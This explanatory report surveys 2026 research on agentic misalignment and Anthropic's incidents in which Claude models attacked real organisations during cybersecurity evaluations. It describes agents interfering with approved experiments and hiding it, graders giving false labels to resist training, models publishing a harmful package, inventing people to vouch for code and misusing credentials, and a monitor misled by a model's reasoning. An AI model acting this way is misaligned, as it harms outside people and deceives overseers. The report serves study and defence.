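As a check from outside the company, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote *AM-Bench*, a set of 35 new scenarios across seven industries, because they consider the original ones contrived. Each agent has ordinary tasks to do and comes across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of data access, along with a way to gain from misconduct. The scenarios are meant to be harder to recognise, so the agent learns of both indirectly through its tools, and nothing is urgent. Ten models each attempted every scenario 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in almost none of them, while Gemini 3 Flash and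 Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of misconduct.

This makes it less likely that Claude had only learned to pass Anthropic's own tests. It doesn't show which part of the training helped, because the companies' models differ in many other ways. Some good results may also come from a model not noticing the opportunity, since Zhang and colleagues found that models could miss the hints completely.

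*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. The group, which includes researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, searched for new situations in which recent models fail. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered without permission in 11 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13, though both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and hid it in 11 of those.

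Another situation put the models in the unfamiliar role of grader. Each had to judge whether a second model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the second model had refused, for example to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The graders were also told in the prompt that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 per cent of cases. When Opus 4.8 was told instead that the "compliant" label would have this effect, its error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74 to 3 per cent.

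Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to prioritise, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday work and no basis for ranking companies. They show that good behaviour on the blackmail test doesn't guarantee honesty in a different job. A stricter definition of compliance cut the error rates to between 7 and 23 per cent, partly because several models declined to give a label. The result matters directly to builders who use a language model as a verifier. They can reduce the risk of dishonest verdicts by not telling the model what the verdicts will be used for.

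### Whether principles can replace realistic worlds

The advice experiment suggests an objection to building elaborate simulations at all. If 3 million tokens of conversation can improve a model's conduct in a simulated office, teaching it good principles may take less work and be more reliable than simulating every office it might work in. Principles also apply to situations that even a detailed simulation omits because nobody thought to list them as workflows.

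However, the comparison behind this objection was between the advice data and imitations of a test, which the model learned from by supervised fine-tuning. It didn't include a realistic environment with working tools, lasting records and colleagues who respond, which might have done better than either.

Principles also leave out local facts. An agent that respects its employer's rules still has to know that refunds above 100 euros need approval, or at least be in the habit of checking the handbook. The models in the grading experiment had a further difficulty. Their written reasoning often appealed to a principle, such as not helping to train a model to assist with surveillance, but they did not understand that acting on it in that role meant declining the task openly instead of giving a false label.

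Training in an environment with little realistic context can also work against good principles. The original refund desk, where nobody can approve anything, would push even a well-taught agent towards paying at once. The gains that survived reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment were in environments that rewarded harmless conduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

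To measure how much protection principles give, a builder could train two copies of a model in the thin refund desk, one of which has first been trained on the advice data, and count each copy's unauthorised payments as training proceeds. If the copy trained on the advice data still asks for approval after thousands of attempts in which it is penalised for asking, principles can make up for some missing context. If its rate of unauthorised payments rises to match the other copy's, the builder still has to add the supervisor.

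## Real systems mistaken for part of an exercise

Agents have already harmed outside organisations by treating real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three such organisations. This is the opposite of the concern about evaluation awareness, which is that an agent will recognise a test and behave differently in it.

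These incidents happened during evaluations, in which Anthropic measured what the models could do without adjusting their parameters. They still matter to anyone who builds a training environment, because the models carried over habits from training and because a training run can have the same faults as these evaluations.

Each model had a capture-the-flag task, in which it had to find a piece of information hidden on another computer in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the evaluations. The prompt set no limits on where to look. The models ran without the filters that protect Anthropic's public products, though they had been through ordinary safety training.

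Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs affected the same organisation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, found nothing else as serious.

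### Three models, three responses

| Model | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Possibly real at first, then simulated | Continued until the session ended |
| An internal research model | Simulated at first, then real | Stopped |

In Opus 4.7's task, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. The model recognised that the website and its users were real, but assumed it had permission because it could reach them from the exercise. In the internal research model's case, the evaluation shut down the assigned target machine after 24 hours. The model looked for a replacement, attacked an unrelated company and stopped when it recognised the company's name.

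Anthropic warned in July that this was not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and encountered different evidence, so the table can't show which is safest. Anthropic still found it encouraging that the newest of the three had stopped.

That encouragement was mostly premature. For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the internal model many times from the point where it had recognised the company. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of these replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its good behaviour in the original run could easily have been luck.

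### Unfamiliar certificates and the year 2026

Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful software package on a public site, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated.

The model didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, so it took the genuine certificates for fakes. The computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and the model also treated this as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

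The date was correct. A model's knowledge comes mostly from text that ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the true date can look like the future. Hobbhahn observed that other models have made the same mistake in tests. An exercise and a real system would both have shown 2026, so the date couldn't help to tell them apart. Unfamiliar certificates are only slightly better evidence, since a model may not know every organisation that issues them.

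Mythos 5 never seriously reconsidered its belief that it was in an exercise. When security companies' automatic scanners installed the package, the model mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise. The package ran on 15 real systems before the site removed it, and the model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1 per cent as such. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original model. But it shows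 that the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it was not trying to protect a plan.

### Why lifelike exercises weaken the evidence

Builders of security exercises deliberately include realistic details, because a model's performance against a crude target is little evidence of what it can do against a realistic one. Anthropic points out that a realistic target is therefore not a clear sign that an agent has left the exercise.

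The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its target is real. It then notices something that 95 per cent of real systems have, such as a registration page that blocks automated visitors. How far this should change its mind depends on how many exercises have the same feature:

| Exercises with the feature | Chance that the target is real, after seeing it |
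|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% |

If exercises are crude, the feature makes it ten times as likely that the system is real, but if they are perfect copies, the agent can learn nothing from it. Builders may remove every sign of artificiality so that an agent doesn't behave well only in exercises, but this also removes the signs that could help it notice when it has left one.

The refund desk has a milder version of this problem. If somebody mistakenly connects its training environment to the shop's live payment system, eight successful attempts at a 300-euro ticket pay out 2,400 real euros. The builder has to prevent the connection, because the agent cannot detect it if the simulation is good.

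This doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5. No ordinary exercise contains a working copy of the internet, and instances of the model could see that most of the evidence suggested the systems were real.

### Whether training in simulations caused the belief

Practice in many simulated worlds may be why models treat the real one as a simulation, but nobody has tested this by training copies of a model with and without simulated worlds. Anthropic says only that its models "may be biased" towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, since many of their training environments are simulated.

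It did find something similar in training. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because, it said, it was in a sandbox anyway. Most of these cases came from computer tasks whose intended solution didn't work. The model was right that the colleague's card wasn't real, but training that rewards such an act, or doesn't penalise it, does nothing to discourage the model from doing it elsewhere.

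Other evidence weakens a simple causal explanation. The behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, which would be unexpected if the reward encouraged it. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident also attacked a real organisation, but it never described its environment as simulated. In all four incidents, the prompt contained the false statement, so the models could have started with the wrong belief without a habit from training.

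There is better evidence that training affects how a model handles the uncertainty. Anthropic built a few environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without, and released the one without. Employees had found that version more usable, and Anthropic had feared that the environments made the model lazy. The released version's rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

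Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midway copy of the model, using a larger set of alignment environments. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The test used a small set of simulated scenarios and another model as the grader, but the result supports the earlier argument that an agent needs practice at reporting failure.

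### Faulty instructions and reckless conduct

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been instructed to attack something and had false information about their surroundings. Anyone with the same information might have mistaken a real website for part of the exercise. On this view, the remedy is to isolate the environment, describe it accurately and monitor what happens in it.

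However, some acts were excessive whatever the model believed. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, and when it couldn't find a free one, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. Security exercises don't normally require this. Even in July, Anthropic said that going to these lengths fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of the model's beliefs. The excuse of believing in a simulation doesn't apply to Opus 4.7, which knew that it was handling real people's data.

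By September, Anthropic had said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty setup.

The replays support the revised view. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, the model said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent either way. It abandoned the plan only when the results included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

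Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than evidence that the company was real. In unedited replays, the model acted against the real company about 69 per cent of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's own system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

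A separate incident further weakens the purely operational account. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and invented people to vouch for it.

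Both accounts can be true, because either a sealed environment or a more careful model would have prevented the July incidents. But sealing the environment doesn't help once an agent is deployed in the real world, because it then has to work with real systems.

### A 5 per cent chance of real harm

Researchers interrupted a replay and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 to 2 per cent or less.

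Suppose that completing the next step is worth 1 unit of benefit and attacking a real system does 1,000 units of harm. These values are invented, but it is realistic for the harm to far exceed the benefit, which is one more point on a test.

| Chance that the target is real | Benefit of continuing | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 50 | −49 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
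| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that the target is real, continuing is a very bad bet, and it is still a bad bet at 1 per cent. The agent should continue only if the probability that the target is simulated is above 99.9 per cent. Mythos 5 kept assessing whether the environment was probably a simulation, when it should have assessed whether the probability was above that threshold.

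The agent can also ask a person whether the target is simulated. If asking lowers the result by 0.1 and always produces a correct answer, the agent can continue in the 95 per cent of cases where the target is simulated and stop in the others. Its expected result is then 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, compared with 0 for stopping at once and −49 for continuing without asking. But many training worlds and evaluations have nobody who can answer.

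### Stating what is in scope

One objection is that an agent following this rule would be useless for security work. It can almost never be 99.9 per cent sure that a realistic exercise is fake, so it would refuse nearly all of them. Its developer would then not know what the model could do for someone who had removed its caution. Training would also fail, because the agent would produce almost no successes to learn from.

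The agent should choose its targets based on permission rather than on whether they are real. The prompt lists the machines and accounts it may attack and the actions it may take, so it doesn't need to work out which systems are real. It leaves everything else alone, even systems that look fake. Someone with the authority to do so has checked the list beforehand, which the agent can't do from inside the exercise.

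Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If an agent is told "You do not have internet access" but somebody has left a connection open, it may explain the contradiction by deciding that the internet is a simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when a connection is open.

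In a training world, the verifier also has to enforce the scope, just as the refund desk's grader has to check for approval. If the verifier checks only whether the agent found the flag, an attempt that left the permitted network gets the same reward as one that stayed inside it.

Scope statements can become less effective as a model continues working. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into replays of Mythos 5's attack, the model stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a model could take many turns after reading its instructions.

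That experiment added the reminder during an attack, and an earlier warning seems to work better. Infobae reports that in replays of the AISI incident, warning the model before it began that it could harm real people cut the attack rate from 83 to 13 per cent. Once it had begun attacking, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when it received explicit evidence that the people were real. Builders should therefore state the scope at the start, repeat it during long tasks, and block forbidden connections with controls the model can't change.

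A list also doesn't cover what the agent should do when the permitted target is unreachable. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into an outside organisation's system.

In one experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task with a valid reason and without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays from the point where its target went down, the model then gave up within four turns every time. The experiment changed only the instructions, not the training, but it is direct evidence that an agent may do less damage if it has a way to report failure.

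### What changed after July

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused, for several weeks, higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. It had also paused external security evaluations of those models and, briefly, its internal ones. Most training had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

When the new monitor detects an attempt to probe or escape an evaluation, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the version used in training so that models would not learn from it how to evade the monitor. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher who had been concerned that the original tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

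A monitor can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A builder who uses a language model as a verifier can run the same comparison.

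Evaluation partners must now confirm that every task has a solution, because agents whose target is offline tend to look for other targets. Anthropic had already flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its own main training mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, during a month-long freeze that began in April. This is one of the few published figures on a laboratory's private training environments.

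Newer models do better, but the tests can't show by how much. In 150 simulated runs of a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody can ethically repeat the test on real victims, so it can't distinguish a model that is reckless only in simulations from one that would repeat the July mistake.

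Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. On 5 November, METR released a report on Anthropic's use of AI in research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that work as separate from the incident investigation.
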